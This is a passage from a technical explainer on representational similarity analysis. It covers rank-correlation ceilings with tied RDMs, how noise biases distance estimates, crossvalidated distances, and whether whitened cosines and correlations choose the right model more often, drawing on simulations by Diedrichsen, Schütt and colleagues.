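Spearman's correlation also has a limit here, which is the square root of the limit for rho-a. All three limits depend heavily on the number of categories.

| Category model | Spearman | rho-a | tau-a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 conditions, 2 categories of 46 | 0.866 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 100 conditions, 10 categories of 10 | 0.498 | 0.248 | 0.165 |

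A rho-a of 0.24 would be a poor result for most models, but it is almost perfect for a model with ten equal categories. Reporting the limit next to the score keeps readers from mistaking it for a poor fit. Dividing the score by the limit would be a mistake when comparing models, because it would again favor models that predict ties. In the four-condition example, the category model would then score 1 and beat the detailed model again.

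When RDMs have ties, rho-a and tau-a stay below 1 even if the RDMs are identical. Comparing system Y, the pair of categories from the earlier examples, with itself gives a Spearman correlation of 1 but a rho-a of 0.686 and a tau-a of 0.533. An RDM that kept Y's categories but ordered the tied entries arbitrarily would have the same rho-a with Y as Y has with itself. This makes rho-a an awkward measure of similarity between two systems whose dissimilarities really are equal. It was designed for ranking models against a common set of data, where a maximum below 1 is not a problem.

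Rho-a and tau-a also cannot reward a model for correctly predicting that distances are equal. Suppose a brain region places all animals equally far apart. The measured order of those distances is then pure noise. A rival model that adds an arbitrary order to the correct categories has the same expected score as the category model, and roughly an even chance of scoring higher in any one experiment. Spearman's correlation would usually pick the category model, which is correct here. Rho-a and tau-a guard against preferring a simplified model to a detailed true one, but they don't penalize needless detail. Testing whether distances are equal requires a score that uses their sizes.

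The choice of coefficient hardly matters when comparing two networks. If neither RDM has ties, rho-a equals Spearman's correlation and tau-a equals tau-b. Some ties can still occur, for example when two inputs leave every unit of a layer at zero or when rounding merges nearby distances, but a few have almost no effect. If a tenth of the entries in one large RDM share a single value and there are no other ties, Spearman's correlation exceeds rho-a by only 0.05% of its value, and tau-b exceeds tau-a by 0.5%. The choice does matter when one of the RDMs comes from category labels, as when a researcher asks whether a layer resembles another network more closely than it resembles a division into classes.

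## How does noise bias the entries of an RDM and tie them together?

A score that uses the sizes of the distances depends on how accurately they were measured. Noise makes ordinary distances too large on average, sometimes by different amounts for different pairs of conditions. It also correlates the errors of different entries, because with K conditions, each condition is part of K − 1 distances. Diedrichsen and colleagues derived formulas for both effects.

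### Why noisy distances are too large

Suppose an experimenter measures all K conditions M times. These repetitions are the partitions, which in fMRI are usually separate scanner runs. Each measured pattern is the true pattern plus noise that averages to zero and is independent from one partition to the next. The simplest estimate of a distance averages the M patterns for each condition and then takes the squared distance between the averages. Write $\boldsymbol\delta_{ij}=\mathbf b_i-\mathbf b_j$ for the true difference between two patterns and $\boldsymbol\epsilon_{ij}$ for the noise that remains in this difference after averaging. The estimate is

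$$\hat d_{ij}=\frac1P\lVert\boldsymbol\delta_{ij}+\boldsymbol\epsilon_{ij}\rVert^2=d_{ij}+\frac2P\,\boldsymbol\delta_{ij}\cdot\boldsymbol\epsilon_{ij}+\frac1P\lVert\boldsymbol\epsilon_{ij}\rVert^2$$

The middle term averages to zero, because the noise lengthens the difference as much as it shortens it. The last term is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative and does not average out. If $s_{ij}$ is the noise variance of the difference in a single partition, averaged over channels, then averaging over M partitions divides it by M. The expected value of the estimate is therefore

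$$E(\hat d_{ij})=d_{ij}+\frac{s_{ij}}{M}$$

This holds for noise of any distribution. If system Y, the pair of categories, is recorded in two partitions with a noise variance of 1 for each condition, then $s_{ij}=2$ and the bias is 1. The expected RDM is then (1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1), which is the same as the noise-free RDM of system Z.

How far the bias distorts the geometry depends on whether it is the same for every pair. Let $\sigma_i^2$ be the noise variance of condition i and $\sigma_{ij}$ the noise covariance between conditions i and j within a partition. Then

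$$s_{ij}=\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2-2\sigma_{ij}$$

Equal and independent noise adds the same bias to every distance, and the Pearson correlation cancels it. But suppose the experimenter discards half the trials of condition 4 because the participant made errors. The noise variance of that condition doubles, and the bias of every distance to it rises from $2\sigma^2/M$ to $3\sigma^2/M$. Condition 4 then looks unusual even if all the true patterns are identical. Positively correlated noise makes two patterns look more alike because it moves them in the same direction.

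Correlated noise is common in fMRI because the blood response to one event lasts up to 30 seconds and overlaps with the response to the next. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, found a severe case in recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex during a decision-making task. The task had 16 conditions, and some tended to follow certain others. The correlations between the 16 activity patterns grouped the conditions much as the task did, which suggested that the region represented the task's structure. But when Cai and colleagues ran the same analysis on computer-generated white noise, the resulting correlations explained 84 ± 12% of the variance in those from the real data.

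The apparent structure came from estimating the patterns by regression. If $\mathbf X$ holds the expected time course of the response to each condition, white noise of variance $\sigma^2$ gives the estimated patterns a noise covariance of $\sigma^2(\mathbf X^\top\mathbf X)^{-1}$, which depends on the order and timing of the events. The 84% comes from one region in a task whose order could not be fully random, so it is not typical of fMRI, but it shows that a plausible RDM can consist mostly of noise bias.

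### Removing the bias and paying for it

The bias arises because the ordinary estimate multiplies noise by itself. Writing $\hat{\boldsymbol\delta}_{ij,m}$ for the measured difference in partition m, the squared length of the average difference is the mean of all M² products between partitions, including the M products of a partition with itself. The crossvalidated estimate leaves those M products out:

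$$\tilde d_{ij}=\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{m}\sum_{n\neq m}\frac{\hat{\boldsymbol\delta}_{ij,m}\cdot\hat{\boldsymbol\delta}_{ij,n}}{P}$$

The noise in one partition is independent of the noise in another, so the product of the two noise terms averages to zero and the expected value of the estimated distance is the true distance. This holds even when the noise is unequal or is correlated within a partition.

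Suppose conditions 1 and 2 of system Y have the same true value, but their measured values differ by 1.0 in the first partition and by −0.4 in the second. The average difference is 0.3, so the ordinary estimate of the squared distance is 0.3² = 0.09. The crossvalidated estimate is the product of the two differences, 1.0 × (−0.4) = −0.40. A true squared distance cannot be negative, but negative estimates are useful. As Schütt and colleagues note, crossvalidated values scatter symmetrically around 0 when the true distance is 0, so positive and negative errors can cancel.

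The example also shows the price, since −0.40 is further from the true value than 0.09. Using fewer products makes the estimate more variable. For Gaussian noise that is independent across channels, the two variances are

$$\mathrm{var}(\hat d_{ij})=\frac1P\left(\frac{2s_{ij}^2}{M^2}+\frac{4s_{ij}d_{ij}}{M}\right),\qquad \mathrm{var}(\tilde d_{ij})=\frac1P\left(\frac{2s_{ij}^2}{M(M-1)}+\frac{4s_{ij}d_{ij}}{M}\right)$$

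The first term in each bracket comes from multiplying noise by noise, and crossvalidation increases it by a factor of M/(M−1). This doubles the term with two partitions but adds only 14% with eight. The second term comes from multiplying noise by the true difference and is the same for both estimates. The formula for crossvalidated distances agrees with the earlier derivation in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam, 2016). The later paper prints the second term with an extra factor P that does not follow from its definitions.

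### A small correlation that decides between two models

To test whether the bias affects which model is chosen, Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated four conditions measured over 50 channels. The noise had a correlation of 0.15 between neighbouring conditions (1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4). Such correlations can arise when an fMRI experiment presents its conditions in a fixed sequence, as many studies of perception do. One model put conditions 1 and 2 in one category and 3 and 4 in another, like system Y, while the other grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4.

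They first simulated pure noise, for which a fair procedure should choose each model half the time. Using ordinary distances and the Pearson correlation, they attributed 76.8% of the data sets to the first model. They report 23.6% for the other model, although the two figures add up to 100.4%. Using crossvalidated distances and the cosine, they attributed exactly 50% to each.

The formula for $s_{ij}$ explains the first result. A correlation of 0.15 lowers the noise variance of the difference between neighbours from $2\sigma^2$ to $1.7\sigma^2$. For pairs 12, 13, 14, 23, 24 and 34, the expected RDM of pure noise is therefore proportional to (0.85, 1, 1, 0.85, 1, 0.85). This RDM has a Pearson correlation of 0.71 with the first model, whose within-category pairs are both neighbours, and −0.71 with the rival, which has no neighbours within a category. The Pearson correlation subtracts the mean,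 which removes the large bias that all pairs share and leaves only the small differences between pairs, and these happen to resemble the first model.

With crossvalidated distances, pure noise is equally likely to favour either of two models. If there are two partitions, reversing the sign of all the noise in one of them gives an equally probable data set in which every distance estimate has the opposite sign, so the comparison favours the other model.

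Diedrichsen and colleagues then added a signal from one of the two models. They made each partition noisier when there were more partitions, which kept the total information constant. The Pearson correlation with ordinary distances identified the correct model in 65.1% of cases on average, regardless of the number of partitions. With two partitions, the cosine with crossvalidated distances was correct less often than the Pearson correlation, but with more than two it was correct more often. Its accuracy rose with the number of partitions because the variance penalty M/(M−1) shrank.

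When the noise was independent across conditions, the Pearson correlation was always more accurate for these two models, though its advantage shrank as the number of partitions grew. Crossvalidation added variance without a compensating benefit here, because the Pearson correlation already cancels the bias that crossvalidation removes.

That result depends on the models. The noise was also independent in the earlier simulation, in which two models differed only in the ratio of their distances and the Pearson correlation stayed at chance. In a fourth simulation, in which the models differed both in their categories and in the size of their distances relative to zero, the cosine was slightly more accurate once there were enough partitions.

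Caplette and Lippé (2026), in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, propose a way to reduce the variance. They show that, for two partitions A and B, the crossvalidated distance between conditions 1 and 2 is a difference between two averages of ordinary squared distances:

$$\tilde d_{12}=\frac{d(1_A,2_B)+d(1_B,2_A)}{2}-\frac{d(1_A,1_B)+d(2_A,2_B)}{2}$$

The first average compares different conditions across partitions. The second compares each condition with itself across partitions, so it measures noise alone. Caplette and Lippé's new version also includes $d(1_A,2_A)$ and $d(1_B,2_B)$ in the first average. With equal, independent Gaussian noise and no signal, this cuts the crossvalidated distance's variance by a quarter, which is halfway to the ordinary distance's variance.

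In recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, the new distances were slightly more consistent across sessions than the standard crossvalidated ones, and in simulations they were closer to the truth. Caplette and Lippé recommend abandoning the standard version wherever partitions are random. The restriction to random partitions matters because the added distances compare patterns from the same partition. The new estimate subtracts the noise variance of each condition but not the noise covariance between conditions, so with the noise correlation of 0.15 it would still make neighbouring conditions look closer than others, by exactly as much as the ordinary distance does.

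### Why the errors of two distances are related

Removing the bias leaves the entries of an RDM dependent on one another. If noise pushes the measured pattern of condition 1 away from all the others, every distance to condition 1 becomes too large. The distances from condition 1 to conditions 2 and 3 share this error even when the noise is independent across conditions.

Suppose all true distances are zero. The noise in the first difference is $\mathbf e_1-\mathbf e_2$, and the noise in the second is $\mathbf e_1-\mathbf e_3$. In each channel, both have variance $2\sigma^2$, and their covariance is $\sigma^2$, the noise variance of condition 1, so their correlation is 0.5. For zero-mean Gaussian variables, the correlation between the squares is the square of the correlation, so distances 12 and 13 have a correlation of 0.25. Distances 12 and 34 share no condition, so their errors are uncorrelated.

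We can do the same calculation for all D distances at once with a contrast matrix $\mathbf C$, which has one row for each pair of conditions and one column for each condition. Each row contains 1 for one condition in the pair, −1 for the other and 0 elsewhere. With four conditions, the row for conditions 1 and 2 is (1, −1, 0, 0), and the row for conditions 1 and 3 is (1, 0, −1, 0). Multiplying $\mathbf C$ by the table of activity patterns gives all D pattern differences.

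If the noise is equally strong and independent for all conditions, the covariance matrix of these differences is proportional to $\mathbf C\mathbf C^\top$. Its diagonal entries are 2. Its other entries are 1 or −1 for pairs that share a condition, depending on the order of subtraction, and 0 for pairs that do not. Distances involve squares, so their covariances are proportional to the squares of these numbers:

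$$\mathbf V=(\mathbf C\mathbf C^\top)\circ(\mathbf C\mathbf C^\top)$$

The symbol $\circ$ means multiplication entry by entry. $\mathbf V$ therefore has 4 on the diagonal, 1 where two pairs share a condition, and 0 elsewhere. For four conditions it is

| | 12 | 13 | 14 | 23 | 24 | 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **12** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **13** | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **14** | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
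| **23** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **24** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| **34** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Ordinary and crossvalidated distances have the same $\mathbf V$ up to scale, since the number of partitions changes only the scale of $\mathbf V$. Noise correlations between channels also change only the scale. In one of Diedrichsen and colleagues' simulations, the noise was so smooth across a cube of 216 voxels that the distances varied as if there were only 15 independent voxels, but the relative sizes of the covariances stayed the same.

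Unequal or correlated noise across conditions changes $\mathbf V$. The term $\mathbf C\mathbf C^\top$ in the formula becomes $\mathbf C\boldsymbol\Sigma_K\mathbf C^\top$, where $\boldsymbol\Sigma_K$ is the K by K noise covariance matrix of the conditions. The derivation also assumes Gaussian noise, but spike counts don't meet this assumption because they vary more at higher rates. Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend taking the square root of firing rates before computing distances, which makes the variance roughly constant.

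### Where the noise is largest

Error correlations of 0.25 between distances that share a condition add up, even though most pairs of distances share none. With 40 conditions there are 780 distances, and each shares a condition with only 76 of the other 779. If the 780 errors were independent, averaging all the distances would reduce the variance by a factor of 780. Under $\mathbf V$, averaging reduces it only by a factor of 39.

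The eigenvectors of $\mathbf V$ show which features of an RDM vary most. Each eigenvector is a list of D numbers, and multiplying it by $\mathbf V$ scales every number by the same factor. This factor, the eigenvalue, is proportional to the noise variance of the corresponding feature.

Each pair of conditions shares a condition with 2(K−2) other pairs, so every row of $\mathbf V$ sums to 4 + 2(K−2) = 2K. The all-ones vector, which describes the mean distance, is therefore an eigenvector of $\mathbf V$ with eigenvalue 2K.

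Next, give each condition a number $a_i$, let these numbers sum to zero, and set each entry of the list to $x_{ij}=a_i+a_j$. Such a list describes how far each condition lies from the rest. A condition with a large positive number has long distances to all the others. Multiplying by $\mathbf V$ gives

$$(\mathbf V\mathbf x)_{ij}=4(a_i+a_j)+\sum_{l\neq i,j}\big[(a_i+a_l)+(a_j+a_l)\big]=K(a_i+a_j)$$

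because the numbers $a_l$ of the remaining conditions sum to $-(a_i+a_j)$. The eigenvalue is K. There are K−1 independent lists of this kind, since K numbers that sum to zero leave K−1 free choices.

The remaining lists are those in which the entries involving each condition sum to zero. They describe which pairs are close or distant after the mean distance and the position of each condition are removed. In such a list, the other entries involving condition i sum to $-x_{ij}$, and so do the other entries involving condition j. Multiplying by $\mathbf V$ therefore gives $4x_{ij}-2x_{ij}=2x_{ij}$, so the eigenvalue is 2. The zero-sum requirement imposes K constraints on D numbers, which leaves D − K = K(K−3)/2 independent lists.

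| What the component describes | Eigenvalue | Number of dimensions | With 40 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 2K | 1 | 80, in 1 dimension |
| How far each condition lies from the rest | K | K−1 | 40, in 39 dimensions |
| Remaining pattern of pairs | 2 | K(K−3)/2 | 2, in 740 dimensions |

Diedrichsen and colleagues divide all the eigenvalues by two and report K, K/2 and 1, which is equivalent because the scale of $\mathbf V$ is arbitrary. They print the dimension of the last component as K(K−3), twice the correct value. For five conditions this would give 15 dimensions in total, although there are only ten distances. As an independent check, subtracting 4 from the diagonal of $\mathbf V$ gives the adjacency matrix of a triangular graph. *Addressing Graph Products and Distance-Regular Graphs* (2016) lists the eigenvalues and multiplicities of this graph. Adding 4 to those eigenvalues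 gives the values in the table, with the last multiplicity equal to K(K−3)/2.

With 40 conditions, the noise variance along the mean distance is 40 times that along most other directions. The component with eigenvalue K contains exactly half of the total noise variance for any number of conditions, so with 40 conditions, half the noise lies in only 39 of 780 dimensions. As an experiment adds conditions, a larger share of its distance pairs becomes uncorrelated, but the noise variance of the RDM's noisiest features grows relative to that of its most reliable ones.

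Any RDM vector splits into these three parts. For system X, the line, the split is

| Pair of conditions | 12 | 13 | 14 | 23 | 24 | 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 1 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Mean distance | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| How far each condition lies from the rest | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Remaining pattern | −2.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.67 | −2.33 |

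The third row arises because conditions 1 and 4 lie at the ends of the line and conditions 2 and 3 lie in the middle. System Y has no such part, because each of its conditions is at distance 0 from one other condition and at distance 1 from the other two. Its vector is a mean of 0.67 plus the remaining pattern (−0.67, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, −0.67).

The split also shows how much the ordinary cosine depends on the mean distance. The products of the entries of X and Y add up to 18, and 13.33 of that comes from their mean distances. The cosine of 0.836 between the two systems therefore depends mainly on the mean, the feature of an RDM that noise makes most variable. For brain data, this is a reason to give the mean less weight, as the whitened scores do.

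### The part of the covariance that V leaves out

$\mathbf V$ describes the noise exactly only when all true distances are zero. When the conditions really differ, the covariance has a second part, which depends on the signal. Write $\boldsymbol\Xi=\mathbf C\boldsymbol\Sigma_K\mathbf C^\top$ for the noise covariance of the pattern differences and $\boldsymbol\Delta$ for the matrix of dot products between the true differences, divided by P. With independent channels, the full covariance of the crossvalidated distances is

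$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{\mathbf d})=\frac1P\left(\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\,\boldsymbol\Xi\circ\boldsymbol\Xi+\frac4M\,\boldsymbol\Delta\circ\boldsymbol\Xi\right)$$

The first term is proportional to $\mathbf V$, and the second is the signal-dependent covariance. On the diagonal, the second term makes large distances more variable than small ones. Off the diagonal, it can reverse the sign of a covariance. For example, condition 2 lies between conditions 1 and 3 on the line of system X. Noise that moves it towards condition 3 lengthens distance 12 and shortens distance 23, so the signal-dependent part of their covariance is negative, while the corresponding entry of $\mathbf V$ is positive. Distances that share no condition remain uncorrelated if the noise is independent across conditions, since $\boldsymbol\Xi$ is then zero for them.

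Diedrichsen and colleagues omit the second term for practical reasons. It depends on the true distances, so an analyst would have to estimate them repeatedly and invert a large matrix each time. In fMRI, it is also hard to separate the spatial structure of the signal from that of the noise. The omitted term grows with the true distances and shrinks more slowly than the noise-only term as partitions are added, so $\mathbf V$ describes the errors least accurately when the signal is strong and there are many partitions.

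## What does whitening change, and does it pick the right model more often?

Whitening corrects for the correlated errors that $\mathbf V$ describes. It multiplies each RDM vector by $\mathbf V^{-1/2}$, the inverse square root of $\mathbf V$, which makes these errors uncorrelated and equally large. The whitened cosine is the cosine between the two transformed vectors. The two inverse square roots combine into $\mathbf V^{-1}$, so

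$$\cos_w(\mathbf d_X,\mathbf d_Y)=\frac{\mathbf d_X^\top\mathbf V^{-1}\mathbf d_Y}{\sqrt{(\mathbf d_X^\top\mathbf V^{-1}\mathbf d_X)(\mathbf d_Y^\top\mathbf V^{-1}\mathbf d_Y)}}$$

For the whitened Pearson correlation, one first subtracts from each vector the mean of its own entries. Writing $\mathbf c_X$ and $\mathbf c_Y$ for the vectors after this subtraction,

$$r_w(\mathbf d_X,\mathbf d_Y)=\frac{\mathbf c_X^\top\mathbf V^{-1}\mathbf c_Y}{\sqrt{(\mathbf c_X^\top\mathbf V^{-1}\mathbf c_X)(\mathbf c_Y^\top\mathbf V^{-1}\mathbf c_Y)}}$$

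Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend a third score, the whitened unbiased cosine (WUC). It is the whitened cosine with crossvalidated distances $\tilde{\mathbf d}$ as the data. The other vector is usually a model's prediction $\mathbf m$, which contains no noise:

$$\mathrm{WUC}=\frac{\tilde{\mathbf d}^\top\mathbf V^{-1}\mathbf m}{\sqrt{(\tilde{\mathbf d}^\top\mathbf V^{-1}\tilde{\mathbf d})(\mathbf m^\top\mathbf V^{-1}\mathbf m)}}$$

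### Less weight on the mean, more on the fine pattern

Multiplying by $\mathbf V^{-1}$ divides each component of an RDM by the corresponding eigenvalue of $\mathbf V$. With K conditions and noise that is equal and independent across them, the divisor is 2K for the mean distance, K for how far each condition lies from the rest, and 2 for the remaining pattern of pairwise distances. With 40 conditions, whitening therefore gives agreement in this remaining pattern 40 times as much weight, relative to agreement in the mean, as the ordinary cosine does.

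Systems X (the line) and Y (the pair of categories) each have four conditions, so the divisors are 8, 4 and 2. The table gives the sums of products for each component before and after division.

| Component | Divisor | X with Y | X with X | Y with Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 8 | 13.33 → 1.67 | 66.67 → 8.33 | 2.67 → 0.33 |
| How far each condition lies from the rest | 4 | 0 → 0 | 32 → 8 | 0 → 0 |
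| Remaining pattern | 2 | 4.67 → 2.33 | 17.33 → 8.67 | 1.33 → 0.67 |
| Total | | 18 → 4 | 116 → 25 | 4 → 1 |

The whitened cosine uses the totals after division. The whitened Pearson correlation leaves out the row for the mean distance:

$$\cos_w=\frac{4}{\sqrt{25\times 1}}=0.800,\qquad r_w=\frac{2.33}{\sqrt{16.67\times 0.67}}=0.700$$

Whitening lowers the cosine from 0.836 because the mean distance now supplies 42% of the agreement between X and Y instead of 74%. It raises the Pearson correlation from 0.575 because it reduces the influence of a feature that Y lacks, the large distances between X's two outer conditions and the rest. With the mean removed, this feature makes up 65% of X's squared length before whitening and 48% after.

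Whitening can also change which model fits best. Suppose the measured RDM is that of system Z, (1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1), and the candidate models are the category model Y and a model that predicts equal distances for all pairs. The ordinary cosine is higher for the equal-distance model (0.962, against 0.943 for Y), but the whitened cosine is higher for Y (0.905, against 0.870). Z and Y have the same pattern of distances and differ only in how large the mean distance is relative to that pattern. Noise produces the largest errors in the mean distance, so the whitened cosine counts this difference less against Y.

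Unlike the Pearson correlation, the whitened cosine doesn't subtract the mean, so its values tend to be high. Diedrichsen and colleagues note that they are often close to 1 for most models, and suggest using the equal-distance model as a baseline. With X as the data, Y's whitened cosine of 0.800 is clearly better than the baseline's 0.577. With the ordinary cosine, the gap is smaller, 0.836 against 0.758.

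The whitened cosine can be zero even when the model and the data separate some of the same pairs. Suppose a rival to Y groups condition 1 with 3 and condition 2 with 4. Both Y and the rival separate condition 1 from 4 and condition 2 from 3, so their ordinary cosine is 0.5. Their whitened cosine is exactly 0, because the shared mean adds 1/3 to the numerator and the opposing fine patterns subtract 1/3. Diedrichsen and colleagues write that the expected WUC is zero only if the model predicts zero distance for every pair that the data separate, but this is true of the ordinary cosine, not the whitened one. Their paper also interprets a zero as meaning that no linear prediction from the model's features to the activity patterns is possible, which is correct. In this example, knowing whether a condition belongs to the pair 1 and 2 doesn't help predict whether it belongs to the pair 1 and 3.

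### Whitening channels is a different operation

Neuroscientists also use "whitening" for a step done before computing the distances. Neighbouring voxels tend to share noise, and some voxels are noisier than others. If $\boldsymbol\Sigma_P$ is the P by P noise covariance matrix of the channels, multiplying the table of activity patterns by $\boldsymbol\Sigma_P^{-1/2}$ makes the noise equal and independent across channels. Euclidean distances between the transformed patterns are Mahalanobis distances between the original ones.

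Suppose two channels each have a noise variance of 1 and a noise correlation of 0.5. The pattern differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have a squared length of 2, but after channel whitening their squared lengths are 1.33 and 4. Shared noise often moves both channels in the same direction, so a difference of (1, 1) is harder to tell from noise than a difference of (1, −1). Channel whitening changes the distances themselves, whereas RDM whitening starts from the finished list of distances and changes how much each feature of the list counts.

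An analyst can do both. Diedrichsen and colleagues show that the noise-only covariance of Mahalanobis distances has the same structure as that of Euclidean distances, so $\mathbf V$ stays the same up to scale. They estimate $\boldsymbol\Sigma_P$ from the fMRI signal that the regression leaves unexplained. With more voxels than time points, this estimate has no inverse, so they shrink its off-diagonal entries towards zero, by 20 to 40% in practice. If the noise is equal and independent across conditions, $\mathbf V$ depends only on K and needs no such estimate.

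### How close whitening comes to the best possible choice

To test whether whitened scores pick the right model more often, you need data from a known model and a benchmark for the best accuracy any method could achieve. Diedrichsen and colleagues used pattern component modelling (PCM) as that benchmark. PCM calculates how probable the measured activity patterns are under each model, without converting them to distances. It assumes that signal and noise both follow normal distributions. When those assumptions hold, comparing these probabilities is the likelihood-ratio test, and no other method can be more accurate on average.

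The simulations closely followed the three designs from Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), which were 5 finger movements, 31 finger combinations and a set of object images. They again used 8 runs, 160 voxels, independent noise and 3,000 data sets for each model at each signal strength. With five fingers, the two models' RDMs had a Pearson correlation of 0.85, so they were hard to separate. Diedrichsen and colleagues scaled all the model RDMs to the same length, varied the signal from zero to a level that allowed fairly high accuracy, and counted how often the true model scored better than a rival.

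In all three designs, the unwhitened Pearson correlation and cosine chose the correct model clearly less often than PCM. Diedrichsen and colleagues report 3 to 12% fewer correct decisions in the 2017 simulations. Whitening substantially improved both scores and in many cases brought them close to PCM. The Pearson correlation improved with ordinary distances and the cosine with crossvalidated distances, so the gain does not depend on crossvalidation.

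Whitening came close to the optimum even though $\mathbf V$ leaves out the signal-dependent covariance. Most of the earlier loss must therefore have come from ignoring the correlations between distances, and modelling their unequal variances could not have added much. This applies to the signal strengths in the simulations. With a very strong signal, the omitted covariance grows, but most methods then choose the correct model anyway.

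### More conditions and less convenient noise

The gain looked larger in the designs with more conditions, but those designs also had different models. To isolate the effect of the number of conditions, Diedrichsen and colleagues relabelled one kind of data set. They started with 5 finger movements in 32 partitions. Then they kept the labels 1 to 5 in the even partitions and called the same movements 6 to 10 in the odd ones, which gave 10 conditions in 16 partitions. Two more rounds of relabelling produced 40 conditions in 4 partitions.

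The information in the data did not change, and PCM's accuracy stayed about constant. The WUC's advantage over the ordinary cosine of crossvalidated distances grew with each step. This fits the rise in the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, from 5 to 40. But the 40 conditions were eight copies of the same five movements, so many true distances were zero. An experiment with 40 different images could show a larger or smaller gain, depending on which features of the RDM separate the models.

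Because $\mathbf V$ is based on the assumption of Gaussian noise, Diedrichsen and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with moderately skewed noise (a chi-squared distribution with 6 degrees of freedom) and with noise that produces extreme values more often than a Gaussian does (a t-distribution with 6 degrees of freedom). In both cases the WUC's advantage again grew with the number of conditions. Both distributions depart only mildly from a Gaussian, and the noise still had the same size for every condition, which is not true of raw spike counts.

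The simulation with spatially smooth noise used the design with 31 finger movements. All methods became less accurate as the noise became smoother, but the whitened scores remained more accurate than the ordinary ones. At the highest smoothness, the whitened Pearson correlation picked the right model in 64.3% of cases and PCM in 62.4%. PCM could be less accurate here because it assumed independent voxels, so it was no longer the likelihood-ratio test for these data and no longer set an upper bound on accuracy. The whitened scores do not need that assumption, because smooth noise changes only the scale of $\mathbf V$, which cancels in the formula.

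### A comparison with ranks included

Schütt and colleagues also included the ordinary and whitened scores in the simulation where they found the rank correlations about equally good. Three of the four authors had worked on the whitening paper, so this separate test did not come from an independent group.

Schütt and colleagues generated the data from AlexNet, a convolutional network for recognising images. Each simulated voxel averaged the activity around one location in a layer, with random weights for the layer's features. They turned these responses into fMRI time courses, with a new image every 4 seconds, and added noise that was correlated over time and between overlapping voxels. The candidate models were 12 processing steps of the network, and the distances were crossvalidated Mahalanobis distances.

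The measure of success was a signal-to-noise ratio. If $S_{im}$ is the score of model m in simulation i, Schütt and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_m\big(\mathrm{mean}_i\,S_{im}\big)}{\mathrm{mean}_m\big(\mathrm{Var}_i\,S_{im}\big)}$$

The numerator measures how far apart the models' average scores are. The denominator measures how much one model's score changes over 100 repetitions of the experiment. In separate versions of the simulation, the repetitions used new people, new images, both or neither.

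The whitened cosine had the highest ratio, followed by the whitened Pearson correlation. The ordinary cosine and Pearson correlation did somewhat worse, and the rank correlations matched or beat these ordinary scores. So when the models are network layers, an analyst may lose no sensitivity by using ranks instead of ordinary scores, but does lose some by using ranks instead of whitened scores.

Whitening had one disadvantage in this test: the simulated blood response to one image overlapped with the response to the next, so the errors of different conditions were not strictly independent. The whitened scores still did better, even with a $\mathbf V$ that the rsatoolbox documentation describes as a simplified estimate. However, the ratio increases when differences between models are consistent, whether or not the true model scores highest, so it measures sensitivity rather than accuracy.

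### Can whitening make the choice worse?

Diedrichsen and colleagues claim that whitened scores are often substantially better than ordinary ones and never worse, and they see no reason to use the ordinary Pearson correlation or cosine. Sometimes whitening doesn't change which model is picked. For example, Y and the rival that groups 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 have the same mean distance and differ only in the fine pattern, where all directions have the same eigenvalue. Whitening therefore rescales the difference between their scores without changing its sign, so the same model scores higher with or without whitening.

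The claim that whitening never does worse comes from simulations rather than a proof, and it fails in a fairly ordinary case. In this case, there are 40 conditions in two categories of 20, and we compare the category model with the equal-distance baseline. As in the simulations, we scale both predictions to the same length, let each model generate half of the data sets, and assume unbiased distances with Gaussian errors. If we leave out the signal-dependent covariance, we can calculate the accuracy of each score directly.

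| Noise across conditions | Signal | $\mathbf V$ used for whitening | Ordinary cosine | Whitened cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and independent | Weak | Correct | 85% | 88% |
| Equal and independent | Twice as strong | Correct | 98% | 96% |
| Correlated within blocks | Weak | Assumes independence | 74% | 68% |
| Correlated within blocks | Weak | Correct | 74% | 75% |

In the second row, whitening slightly reduces accuracy even though $\mathbf V$ is exactly right. The equal-distance model has only a mean distance, so its signal lies entirely in the noisiest direction. With the weak signal, the whitened cosine identifies category data almost every time and equal-distance data 77% of the time, while the ordinary cosine is right 85% of the time for both. When the signal is doubled, the whitened cosine has almost no room to improve on category data, and its errors on equal-distance data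 bring its average below the ordinary cosine's. Both scores are already accurate at that signal strength.

A wrong $\mathbf V$ does more damage. In the last two rows, the experimenter measures each category in its own block, and slow drift gives the conditions within a block a noise correlation of 0.2. The drift shifts all the conditions in a category together, so it creates errors in the pattern that separates the two categories. If $\mathbf V$ is computed as though the noise were independent, the whitened cosine gives this pattern a large weight, as if it were reliable, and does 6 percentage points worse than the ordinary cosine. Using the correct $\mathbf V$ removes this loss.

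The remedy is to build $\mathbf V$ from an estimate of the noise covariance between conditions, $\boldsymbol\Sigma_K$. For fMRI, this estimate follows from the regression that estimates the patterns. Diedrichsen and colleagues give the formula but do not simulate what happens when the estimate is wrong. Their tests of the whitened scores used noise that was independent across conditions, so $\mathbf V$ had the right structure except for the omitted signal term.

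A wrong $\mathbf V$ does not bias the WUC towards either model when the data are pure noise, because reweighting crossvalidated distances leaves their expected value at zero. Ordinary distances can produce such a bias. When noise was correlated between neighbouring conditions, the Pearson correlation of these distances attributed 76.8% of pure-noise data sets to one of two category models. Those models differ only in the fine pattern, so whitening with the standard $\mathbf V$ would not change this figure. PCM would show a similar bias if it assumed independent conditions, so Diedrichsen and colleagues prefer the WUC when $\boldsymbol\Sigma_K$ is uncertain.

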